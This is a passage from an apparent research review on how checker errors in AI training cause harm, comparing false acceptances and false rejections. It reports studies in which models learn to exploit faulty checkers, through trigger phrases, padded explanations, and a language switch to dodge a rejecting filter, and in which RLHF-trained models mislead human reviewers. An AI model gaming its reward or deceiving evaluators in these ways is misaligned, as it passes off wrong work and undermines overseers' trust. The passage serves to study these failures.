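The errors multiply both signals by J = 1 − a − b, which statisticians call Youden's index. With a = 5% and b = 10%, J is 0.85, and swapping the two rates would not change it. Training makes right answers more likely if J is positive and wrong answers more likely if it is negative. If J is zero, the rewards favor neither.

By contrast, how strongly an acceptance supports the work being right depends on the ratio (1 − b)/a. Suppose a strict checker has a = 0 and b = 70%, and a lenient one has a = 70% and b = 0. Everything the strict checker accepts is right, whereas an acceptance by the lenient one multiplies the odds that the work is right by only 1.43. Yet both have J = 0.3, so by this calculation they are equally good for training.

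Rad and colleagues tested both checkers by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, to write Python programs and flipping the checker's verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8% of 594 validation problems before training and 20.8% after training on unaltered verdicts. It reached 16.0% with the strict checker and 14.6% with the lenient one. With J = 0 it barely improved, and with J = −0.1 it fell to 0.16%.

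The lenient checker did worse by 1.4 percentage points, which is only about eight problems. The difference may come from a step that the calculation above leaves out. GRPO divides each signal by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is small when nearly all attempts get the same verdict. On a problem where 12.8% of attempts are right, the strict checker accepts about 4% of attempts and the lenient one about 74%, so the division strengthens the strict checker's signal more. In a very large group, that signal would be 2.3 times as strong as the lenient checker's. In groups of eight, the size Rad and colleagues used, it is only about 1.25 times as strong, because the strict checker often rejects all eight attempts and the model then learns nothing from them.

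The lenient checker gives the weaker training signal when fewer than half of the attempts are right, an equal one at half, and the stronger one above half. Random false acceptances are therefore somewhat worse for training on hard problems, and random false rejections are somewhat worse on easy ones.

Some models can learn despite a lot of random error. In another study that Gupta and Joshi survey, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes J 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped the rewards for 30%, even though J was then 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

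### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Most checkers don't err at random. A test suite that misses a certain bug will miss it every time. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error systematic if it depends on a property of the question or the answer. The rates a and b can then change during training as the model learns to produce or avoid that property, so the J measured at the start may not last. An exploitable error is a false acceptance that a model can learn to trigger reliably.

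Egashira and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers. A program can check these answers exactly, so the researchers could add chosen kinds of errors to an exact checker and still know the models' true accuracy.

| Error added to the exact checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Moderate random errors of either kind | It rises more slowly but ends at a similar level |
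| Rejects right answers in a common format | It rises more slowly but ends at a similar level |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | It stalls below the level that exact checking reaches |
| Accepts any answer that contains a certain word | It stalls or collapses, depending on the word |

One trigger word was a polite opening. The model learned to begin with it and then did mostly sound arithmetic, but its accuracy stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under the exact checker. Another trigger word was associated with writing out a pretend computer calculation and making up the result, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

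The difference depends on how the exact checker scores answers that contain the trigger. Rewarding a common trigger does limited harm if those answers are better than average, but if they are worse, training reinforces a bad method until it replaces the good one. A rare trigger found in worse answers tends to disappear before the model can exploit it. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model also failed to exploit an error that occurred only half the time, because the trigger gave too little advantage.

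A checker's false-acceptance rate at the start of training is a poor predictor of how much harm it will do. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers at first but did more harm, probably because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

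In the same experiments, models worked around false rejections. One checker rejected every right answer written in English, so b began close to 100%. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive text that made the language-identification program misidentify the language. Both models then improved at arithmetic. This works only if the checker can accept some right answers. If it rejects everything in a subject, the model has no accepted answers in that subject to learn from.

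These errors were planted in a simple task, but models have also found errors that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe an AI judge that tended to approve a stock opening phrase. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs consisted of that phrase. With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers, so chance can partly determine whether a model finds an exploitable error.

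A search can quickly find a wrong answer that a faulty checker accepts. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) built deliberately faulty checkers for mathematical answers and for commands to other software. For each checker, in at least 94 of 100 trials, a simple search through a fixed set of answer templates took no more than two tries to find a wrong answer that passed. Ray chose the templates with such faults in mind, so the result shows how quickly a search succeeds when a suitable answer is available to it. It doesn't show how often a model will have such an answer available.

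### Degrading an exact checker in seven ways

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of faults. Models had to explain why a software rule allowed or blocked an action. Each action had ten features, such as the tool in use and the user's role. A program could work out exactly which features decided each case, and it gave high scores to explanations that named those features and no others.

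The researchers then trained a model against this exact checker and against seven degraded versions of it. Before this training, the model scored 0.731 out of 1 on new cases, and training with the exact checker raised the score to 0.871 on average. The degraded versions led to four kinds of result:

- Two checkers ignored superfluous features, so the model learned to pad its explanations, for example by naming eight features where three decided the case. In one run with such a checker, the true score fell to 0.667 while the checker reported 0.940.
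- A checker that looked only at the final decision gave full marks almost immediately. In 137 of 150 training steps, the model then had nothing to learn from, and it ended at 0.714.
- A checker that misread features at random taught the model less as the errors became more common. With 15% of features misread, the model ended at 0.678 in one run and 0.648 in another.
- Three checkers did little or no harm because they still ranked better explanations above worse ones. One used an outdated rule, one merged similar features, and one was a language model.

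Over-generous checkers did 2.3 times as much damage as over-strict ones for the same amount of misranking that reached the model's updates. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the work with different software and models, over-generous checkers were again worse. The ratio was 3.2, but the interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5, so the size of the ratio is very uncertain. Over-strict checkers can still do harm. Random misreading at 15% made the checker too harsh on average and did about as much total damage as padding.

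Arunkumar and colleagues also cite an experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues with the opposite result. With random errors on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, false rejections did more harm than false acceptances. The calculation with the standard deviation predicts this if the model already solved more than half of the problems.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

Even errors that recur on every attempt can be harmless to training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 short programming tasks, varying only the tests that decided the reward. Some runs used the original tests, about three per task, and the others used about a hundred extra tests per task instead.

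The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points. But on new tasks, the model trained with the original tests did only 0.20 points worse than the model trained with the extra tests. The statistical upper bound on this gap was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point threshold for a meaningful difference that Zhang set before the experiment.

Part of the explanation is that only about half of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests were actually wrong. Even so, training rewarded well over a thousand wrong programs, apparently without teaching the model to write more of them. The share of false acceptances was as high in the first training steps as later, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. In the largest group of such errors, all 55 programs were different, so there was no common trick for the model to learn.

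Two other small models gave similar results, and Gupta and Joshi report that the false acceptances did not increase over 800 steps. Zhang makes no claim about longer training or larger models. A more capable model might find a pattern that these models missed.

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the harm an error does depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model can find and reproduce it. This narrows the second premise, since training multiplies the false acceptances a model can exploit but may leave others unchanged. The evidence comes mostly from mathematics problems, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

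The refined claim also affects how developers should test a checker. Error rates on a fixed set of outputs don't show what a model will learn to produce, so Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, and looking for answers that fool the checker. Zhang found that sampling only 16 programs per task from the untrained model was enough to predict fairly well which tasks would later reward wrong code.

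Using an exact checker occasionally can limit the damage once training begins. When Egashira and colleagues used one in every tenth step, accuracy kept rising where it would otherwise have stalled. To prevent a collapse, they had to use one in every second step, and even then the model usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct reasoning. For most work, a developer who could run an exact check that often would have little need for the faulty one.

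### Noticing the error later

A false acceptance does less harm if someone notices it before or soon after acting on the work. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that training can make such errors harder to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve, to train small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. The reward came from a model that imitated people's ratings or, for programs, from two easy tests that stood in for a person's quick check.

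People then judged the outputs, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Training the models raised people's approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points but barely improved correctness. In one of the story experiments, people accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after. For wrong programs, the acceptance rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained models made up more convincing evidence and wrote wrong programs that passed people's own tests.

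Later work has weakened this result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the effect. The code cut most stories so short that the model lacked the information to answer correctly, and the reward model scored answers without seeing the story. The model could therefore gain reward only by making its answers sound correct. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these bugs in one of the story experiments, training raised both accuracy and reward.

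Wen and colleagues reply that people in a hurry can't check a long text either, so the restriction was realistic. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with people. The higher false-acceptance rates still measure how people judged those models, but they are weak evidence about what ordinary training does.

Newer evidence supports parts of the premise. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised both users' satisfaction and the amount of misleading language, such as empty rhetoric and unverified claims. This suggests that approval can rise while honesty falls, but it doesn't directly show that users accepted more wrong answers. *EduPanel* (2026) tested whether experts notice mistakes by an AI judge that rates teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. They also seldom acted on what they noticed, revising 21% of their own ratings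 where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that mistakes in AI-written research will be harder to find than mistakes in human research. If training rewards work that looks right to reviewers, the remaining errors will be ones that reviewers miss. AI models may also use arguments that people can't follow, and they can produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry. This is a prediction about future research, not a measurement.

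Experts can still catch some of these mistakes when they have time. In *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), referees often found that AI systems explained the routine parts of a proof meticulously but glossed over the hardest steps, or cited papers that did not contain the claimed result. A reviewer who knows this pattern can check the hardest steps first, though a model trained against such reviewers might learn to disguise gaps in those steps.

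Using accepted work can also expose errors that every reviewer missed. A faulty program may crash, and a false theorem may contradict a later one. Nobody uses rejected work, so a false rejection can be harder to discover. The third premise is strongest when a mistake has no visible effect until it has done serious damage.

### Second chances for rejected work

The fourth premise relies on a difference in motive. People have a reason to appeal when a checker rejects their correct work, but they usually have no reason to complain when it accepts their wrong work. A system can include an opponent who challenges acceptances, as debate does, but the designer has to provide one.

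Gupta and Joshi describe a training method in which a small AI judge rechecks only the answers that a program has rejected. This improved the trained model's accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 percentage points and made each training step 6% longer. Another combination of a program and an AI judge improved accuracy by 2.3 points but took 25.7% more training time.

An appeal also gives wrong work another chance to be accepted, and the study of the small judge did not report how many wrong answers the judge accepted. If a model can learn to trigger that judge's errors, the appeal gives it a way to get wrong work accepted that the original program did not.

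Appeals also work badly when right work is rare, because rechecking every rejection takes a lot of effort and recovers little of it. The premise fails altogether if every available checker rejects the work for the same reason. For example, resubmitting a correct program can't help if every checker requires a function name that the task never mentions.

The comparison with false acceptances is also partly unfair, because a careful user can recheck accepted work before acting on it. On hard problems, there is much less accepted work than rejected work to recheck. In the earlier example of 10,000 attempts, the checker accepted 585 and rejected 9,415. Rechecking the 585 would catch many of the 495 wrong acceptances, provided the user has a second checker that does not repeat the first one's mistakes.

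### Learning only from rejections

The method that Xu and colleagues used to train models only on the rejections of a complete but unsound checker has four steps:

1. The model makes 16 attempts at a problem, and the checker accepts or rejects each one.
2. Training makes the rejected attempts less likely and gives no direct reward to the others.
3. The push against a rejected attempt weakens as the attempt becomes less likely than it was under the original model.
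4. The method multiplies every push in the group by the share of the 16 attempts that passed.

The third step keeps training from pushing the model ever further from answers it has already stopped giving. The strength of the push is 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r is the attempt's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, and β controls how sharply the push fades. With β = 1, the strength is 1 when the probability has not changed and 0.18 when it has fallen to a tenth of its original value.

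The fourth step deals with the main weakness of learning from rejections, which is that the model learns what to avoid but not what to do instead. If all 16 attempts fail, making them less likely may only make other wrong answers more likely, so the method ignores the group. If four pass, it penalizes the other twelve at a quarter of full strength. When Xu and colleagues removed this weighting, the results got worse.

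The method avoids rewarding false acceptances, but it can't identify them. When rejected answers become less likely, all the others can become more likely, including wrong ones that pass. Suppose training removed every program that the tests reject and left the proportions among the rest unchanged. On the TACO problems, where 64.5% of Qwen3-4B's passing programs were wrong, the model would still be wrong 64.5% of the time. That would be a large improvement on its error rate of about 94% before training, but it would take a sounder checker to identify which passing programs are wrong.

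The method solved more problems within 16 attempts than standard GRPO in nine of ten comparisons across two models and five benchmarks. The exception was the larger model on a set of mathematics problems, where it checked its own answers and flagged too few of the wrong ones to learn much.

The advantage depends on how many attempts the user can make. The table gives the share of CodeContests problems for which Qwen3-4B produced at least one correct program.

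| Attempts | Before training | Standard GRPO | Rejections only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 37.2% | 26.9% |
| 4 | 33.5% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| 16 | 41.2% | 43.8% | 50.5% |
| 512 | 51.1% | 48.5% | 67.0% |

Standard GRPO concentrates on answers that already pass, so it improves the first attempt but reduces variety. Learning only from rejections preserves variety, but a user who makes 512 attempts needs a good checker to find the right one. Rewarding acceptances worked better here for someone who will use a single answer, even though about a fifth of the original model's accepted programs were wrong. This counts against the strongest version of the argument, that any reward for wrong work does more harm than rewarding right work does good.

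The method also depends on the checker being complete. A test that wrongly demands a particular function name would make correct programs that use another name less likely, and the method has no direct reward for right answers to counteract this. Exploitable errors in the checker also remain a risk. A wrong answer that always passes earns no reward, but training never penalizes it, so it can become more common as rejected answers disappear.

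## The argument that rejecting right work matters as much

Any use of a checker that relies on its rejections, including a method that learns only from them, does harm when they are wrong. People who think false rejections matter as much as false acceptances can make three claims. First, overseers are most likely to reject right work on problems where an AI system is better than they are. Second, training on such rejections teaches a model to produce what the checker recognizes instead of what is right. Third, people ignore or override a checker that rejects too much, so its soundness no longer protects anyone.

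### When the overseer is wrong

Suppose an expert marks an AI system's answers by comparing them with the expert's own, which are wrong 5% of the time. Suppose also that the two err independently and never give the same wrong answer. If half of the system's answers are wrong, about 5% of the expert's rejections are mistakes. If only 2% of the system's answers are wrong, about 71% are. The expert rejects the same share of right answers in both cases, but the better system gives fewer wrong answers.

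This problem arose in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026), which collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics from experts, who also supplied the answers. At first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to get several wrong. When Chandra and colleagues consulted the experts, all but one of these apparent errors turned out to come from subtle mistakes in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected them, Astra had 49 of the 50 answers right.

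The experts could settle these disputes because a typical problem takes a leading specialist about a day or less. They had reason to recheck their solutions because Astra's answers differed from theirs. An answer that matched a faulty solution would have passed without a recheck, so this process could reveal false rejections but not false acceptances. A training program that used the uncorrected solutions as its answer key would have penalized Astra for these correct answers.

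Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, looked for similar mistakes in six existing collections of physics problems. For three of them, physicists reviewed 152 cases in which the original grading had marked every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol wrong. They attributed the failure to the model in only four cases, and to the problem, the answer key or the grading program in the other 148.

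Most of those 148 cases provide little evidence about whether AI systems outdo their overseers. In two of the three collections, the usual fault was again that a program failed to recognize equivalent expressions, and any physicist reading those answers would have accepted them. Other problems were ambiguous and had no single right answer to reject. Only the cases with a wrong reference solution show an expert making a mistake that the model avoided.

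Two collections written by specialists give better evidence. On CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and liquids, experts repaired the question or the reference solution for 29 of the 50 problems and dropped one. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% under the same grading method. On CritPt, the model's published score was 32.3% on 70 problems. Ansari and colleagues had physicists work out their own answers to 56 of these. Graded against those answers, the model scored 82.6% on the original questions. Even if it had failed all of the other 14, its score on the full set would have been 66%.

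### Rejections on hard problems

As an AI system improves, a larger share of the checker's rejections are mistaken, even if its false-rejection rate stays the same. That rate is also higher on hard problems. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and judge one another's answers without an answer key, and measured a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it. The models rejected 49.0% of right answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest, which are the rates Gupta and Joshi cite.

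The judges often solved the problem themselves and compared results, which works badly when the judge can't solve it. On hard problems, 39.1% of the mistaken rejections contained an error in the judge's own solution. This method can do worse than chance. Suppose a question has three options and the judge always picks a wrong one. It then rejects every right answer, and it accepts half of the wrong answers if they are evenly split between the two wrong options. Zhou and colleagues give this explanation for judges that did worse than chance on hard reasoning questions with few options.

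The same study also supports the other side of the dispute. One of its judges accepted 32% of a weak model's wrong answers but 83% of a strong model's. Weak models tended to contradict themselves or make arithmetic mistakes, while a strong model's wrong solution was often consistent throughout. On the same problems, judges accepted right answers from strong models slightly more often than right answers from weak ones. So false rejections increase because a better producer solves problems that are too hard for the judge, not because judges reject more of its right answers to the same problems.

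The number of errors of each kind depends on the base rate of right answers. Suppose a system gets 980 of 1,000 answers right, and a judge accepts 83% of the wrong answers and rejects 10% of the right ones. The judge wrongly accepts about 17 answers and wrongly rejects 98, even though it is very bad at spotting errors.

One reply is that checking is easier than solving, so an overseer can reliably judge work that it could not have produced. *Hard2Verify* (2025) offers some support. Three models judged each step of their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and they judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had got right when solving. But a judge that approved every step would be correct on exactly the share of steps that were right, so the result shows only that the models did better than approving everything. The models were also judging their own work, which is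 a different task from judging the work of a stronger system.

The reply works best for claims with certificates. Lean's kernel can accept a proof of a theorem that none of its users could have proved, because it only has to check the proof, not find it. When there is no certificate, an overseer often has little to check an answer against except their own solution.

### What models learn from wrong rejections

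Correcting false rejections shows how much they hurt training. In the TinyV study, Xu and colleagues trained two models on 5,000 mathematics problems chosen because an answer-matching program had rejected right answers to them. They trained each model twice, once with the program alone deciding the reward and once with a small AI judge rechecking whatever the program rejected. The table gives each trained model's score on four sets of test problems.

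| Model and reward | Hard-to-check answers | MATH | AMC | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, program alone | 58.6% | 72.4% | 44.6% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rejections rechecked | 68.7% | 73.4% | 43.4% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, program alone | 62.7% | 79.8% | 48.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rejections rechecked | 69.1% | 80.8% | 53.0% | 37.0% |

This method raised average accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points. Most of that gain came from the 250 problems in the first column, which Xu and colleagues picked because programs have trouble checking the answers. Across the other three sets, the average gain was 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. An AI model graded the hard-to-check answers, so part of the large gain there could reflect skill at satisfying AI judges.

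False rejections hurt training mainly because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when the checking program rejects every attempt. Early in one training run, the program rejected every attempt at half of the problems, while stronger AI judges did so for only 35%. The model therefore learned nothing from about 15% of the problems, although it had solved them at least once. These were probably hard problems, where the model learns the most from a rare success.

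Developers can avoid such rejections by training only on problems with simple answers, but that has a drawback too. When Xu and colleagues trained both models on 5,000 problems that the program could easily check, the models scored 53.0% and 55.8% on the hard-to-check test, below even the models trained with the program's false rejections. This is the best evidence that training can favor answers a checker can verify over answers that are right. It isn't conclusive, because the two sets of training problems differed in other ways. Qwen2.5-Math-7B got its best AMC score, 56.6%, after training on the easily checked problems.

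Other repairs have had mixed results. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that sends about 10% of a program's rejections to a small AI checker, estimates the false-rejection rate and uses it to adjust the training signal. When researchers made the checker reject certain formats, models scored 31.2 when trained with this correction and 20.4 without it. With an ordinary checker, the gain was at most 2.8 points. Replacing a standard matching program with a far more accurate AI checker called xVerify added only 0.8 points.

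Learning to satisfy the checker also does little harm if right answers can be written in the form it accepts, as Egashira and colleagues found when Qwen switched to Chinese under a checker that rejected English. Gupta and Joshi note one case in the same experiments where false rejections did more than slow learning. OLMo ended with lower accuracy when the checker rejected half of its right answers at random, which a model cannot avoid by changing format.

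False rejections do lasting damage when the checker rejects right work in every form. For example, an honest argument can lose a debate because it is unstable, and training would then teach the model to stop making it. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey recommends that developers make acceptances as reliable as possible, but Rad and colleagues recommend maximizing J, which counts the two error rates equally.

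### Alarms that people ignore

A checker protects people only if they act on its verdicts. Programmers have decades of experience with static analysers, which are checkers they can ignore. A static analyser's false alarm is a rejection of correct code.

Bessey, Block, Chelf and colleagues (2010), in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, describe what they learned from selling the analyser Coverity. When more than 30% of warnings were false, this easily caused problems. People ignored the tool, and real bugs got lost among the false alarms. Users also tended to call a correct warning false if they didn't understand it, which reduced their trust further. The company aimed for fewer than 20% false warnings and, to do so, accepted that it would miss some bugs. For years the company left out checks for errors in programs that do several things at once, because it could find such errors but struggled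 to explain them to users.

The 30% is the share of warnings that are mistaken, not the false-rejection rate. It rises as an AI system's work improves, because there are fewer wrong outputs to flag, so overseers can lose trust in a checker even if the checker hasn't become less accurate.

Once people start overriding a checker, its soundness disappears quickly. Suppose a sound checker rejects 40% of right work, and its users, tired of this, approve half of all rejected work without reading it. Together, the checker and its users now accept half of all wrong work. A checker that accepts 5% of wrong work would let through only a tenth as much if people followed its verdicts.

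However, people also ignore warnings that are true. During one week in 2009, Google engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from an analyser called FindBugs. They filed bug reports for 44% of these but fixed only 16%, according to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018). Many of the warnings described real bugs that were too minor to fix. Google later began to count any warning that developers don't act on as an "effective false positive", and it expects these to make up less than 10% of each analysis's warnings.

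The timing of a checker's warnings can matter more than their accuracy. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) reports that developers fixed almost none of the warnings from an analyser called Infer when they received them as lists. When they saw the warnings during the review of each new code change, they fixed more than 70%, although the analysis and its false-alarm rate were the same.

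Some checkers reject a lot but keep their users. Programmers can't run code that a compiler rejects, and they can usually see what to change. Mathematicians whose valid argument fails in Lean can add the missing steps. The third claim therefore applies mainly to checkers that people can bypass and whose rejections they can't easily understand or fix. A panel that turns down an AI system's proposal because nobody on it can follow the reasoning is one such checker, since the system can't do much about the objection and an impatient manager can overrule it.

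### Weighing the two costs

On another view, neither error is worse in general, because their costs differ from case to case. Let q be the probability that a piece of work is right, given everything the overseer knows, including the checker's verdict. Let A be the cost of a false acceptance and R the cost of a false rejection, each measured against the correct verdict. Accepting the work has an expected cost of (1 − q)A, and rejecting it has an expected cost of qR. Accepting is at least as good as rejecting when (1 − q)A ≤ qR, which rearranges to:

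Accept if q ≥ A / (A + R)

If the two errors are equally bad, the overseer should accept work that is at least 50% likely to be right. For the software in a pacemaker, a false acceptance might be 100 times as bad as a false rejection, so the threshold is 100/101, or about 99%. For a list of molecules to try in a cheap laboratory test, a false acceptance wastes an afternoon, while a false rejection might mean missing a treatment. If the false rejection is 10 times as bad, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%.

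The rule also shows when a checker is worth consulting. If half of the submissions are right, the earlier checker, which accepts 5% of wrong work and rejects 10% of right work, leaves the overseer with accepted work that is right about 95% of the time and rejected work that is right about 9.5% of the time. The overseer should reject the pacemaker software even if it passes, because a 95% chance of being right is too low. A 9.5% chance is high enough for the molecules, so the overseer should try even the ones that fail. The verdict affects the decision only if a false acceptance does between about a tenth and 18 times as much harm as a false rejection.

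The pacemaker's overseer needs a checker with a lower false-acceptance rate, and reducing false rejections alone would barely help. The chemist needs one with a lower false-rejection rate, because false rejections matter more in the chemist's work.

The rule assumes that the overseer must decide immediately. Suppose the overseer can instead run a further check that is always correct and costs c. The check is worth running if c is less than both (1 − q)A and qR. With A = 100, R = 10 and c = 2, the overseer should run it whenever q is between 20% and 98%. Without that option, the overseer would accept when q is above about 91% and reject otherwise.

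### Inductive risk

In philosophy of science, inductive risk is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, a scientist who accepts one must decide how much evidence is enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. He would ask for stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. In the rule above, A is much larger for the drug.

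Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject anything. They can report the probability q and let whoever acts on it judge how bad each kind of error would be. The same division of labor would suit AI oversight, because one checker could serve users with very different thresholds.

Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) gives a reason this division is hard to maintain. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Somebody has to classify the borderline slides before anyone can calculate a probability. Counting them as tumours makes a false alarm about dioxin more likely, and counting them as healthy makes missing a real danger more likely. The scientist who classifies the slides is therefore already trading one error against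 the other.

People who grade AI systems face similar choices. Chandra and colleagues found that two problems in their physics collection did not fully specify which conventions to use, so they accepted answers under any convention the AI systems had chosen. If they had insisted on the expert's convention, the systems' measured accuracy might have been lower even though their physics was the same.

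### A calculation for drug approval

In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) quantified this trade-off for drug approval in the United States. A clinical trial is a checker, and its false-acceptance rate is the chance that an ineffective drug passes. The conventional limit on this rate is 2.5% for every disease. They used data on the burden of disease to estimate the harm of exposing patients to the side effects of an ineffective drug and the harm of withholding an effective one. They then looked for the trial design with the lowest expected harm.

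For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few effective treatments, the best limit was about 24% to 28%. For prostate cancer, which patients often survive for many years, it was a little over 1%. If the estimates of harm are right, the conventional 2.5% is too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer.

These limits are values of a, so they can't be compared directly with the threshold for q. To convert one into the other, we need the base rate and the false-rejection rate. Suppose half of the drugs in trials work and the trials pass 90% of those. About 78% of approved drugs would then work with a limit of 25%, and about 97% with a limit of 2.5%.

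A calculation that keeps the base rate fixed leaves out how producers respond. If approval became easier, companies might submit weaker drugs, and a smaller share of approved drugs would be effective. This problem is greater in AI training, because the model changes in response to the checker's verdicts. In training, the harm A from a false acceptance has to include all the later wrong work it teaches the model to produce. Likewise, R has to include what the model fails to learn when the checker rejects a rare success.

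### When nobody knows the numbers

An overseer who can't estimate the costs exactly may still be able to put bounds on their ratio. Suppose a false acceptance is at least as costly as a false rejection and at most 100 times as costly. The threshold for accepting work then lies between a 50% and a 99% chance that it is right. The overseer can accept work that is more than 99% likely to be right and reject work that is less than 50% likely to be right, and needs the exact ratio only for work in between.

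Estimating the probability that an answer is right is harder when the AI system is more capable than the overseer. The judge that accepted 32% of a weak model's wrong answers accepted 83% of a strong model's. If it rejected 10% of right answers from both, its acceptance would multiply the odds that an answer is right by 2.8 for the weak model but only by 1.08 for the strong one. Its approval would then be almost no evidence that the strong model's answer is right, and an overseer who had measured the judge only on the weak model would not know this.

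Measuring again on the strong model requires a trusted standard, and the overseer's answers may be less reliable than the model's. The expert with a 5% error rate would conclude that a system with a 2% error rate was wrong 6.9% of the time. Using several independent experts or rechecking every disagreement could reduce this problem, but both take the most effort on the problems where the overseer most needs help.

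If the overseer knows how much harm each mistake would do but has no idea how likely the work is to be wrong, they can compare the worst cases. Accepting does at most A harm and rejecting does at most R, so a cautious overseer accepts only if A is smaller than R. Treating the unknown probability as 50% leads to the same decision. But this decision doesn't depend on the work itself, so when accepting wrong work would be dangerous, the overseer rejects everything, including all the right work the AI system was supposed to contribute.

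If the overseer can estimate neither the probability that the work is right nor the harm from each kind of error, they cannot calculate which verdict is better, but they may be able to make an error less harmful or the work easier to check. Trying the work on a small scale, where people can undo it, limits the harm from a false acceptance, and letting the producer revise and resubmit limits the harm from a false rejection. The overseer can also ask for a certificate that lets a simpler checker decide whether the work is right.

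These measures fail for work that people can use only once and at full scale, or that has no certificate. They can also fail if an AI system behaves well in a small trial but differently when the stakes are higher. An overseer who then follows a rule such as "when in doubt, reject" is still weighing the harm of accepting wrong work against the harm of rejecting right work, but without having estimated either.
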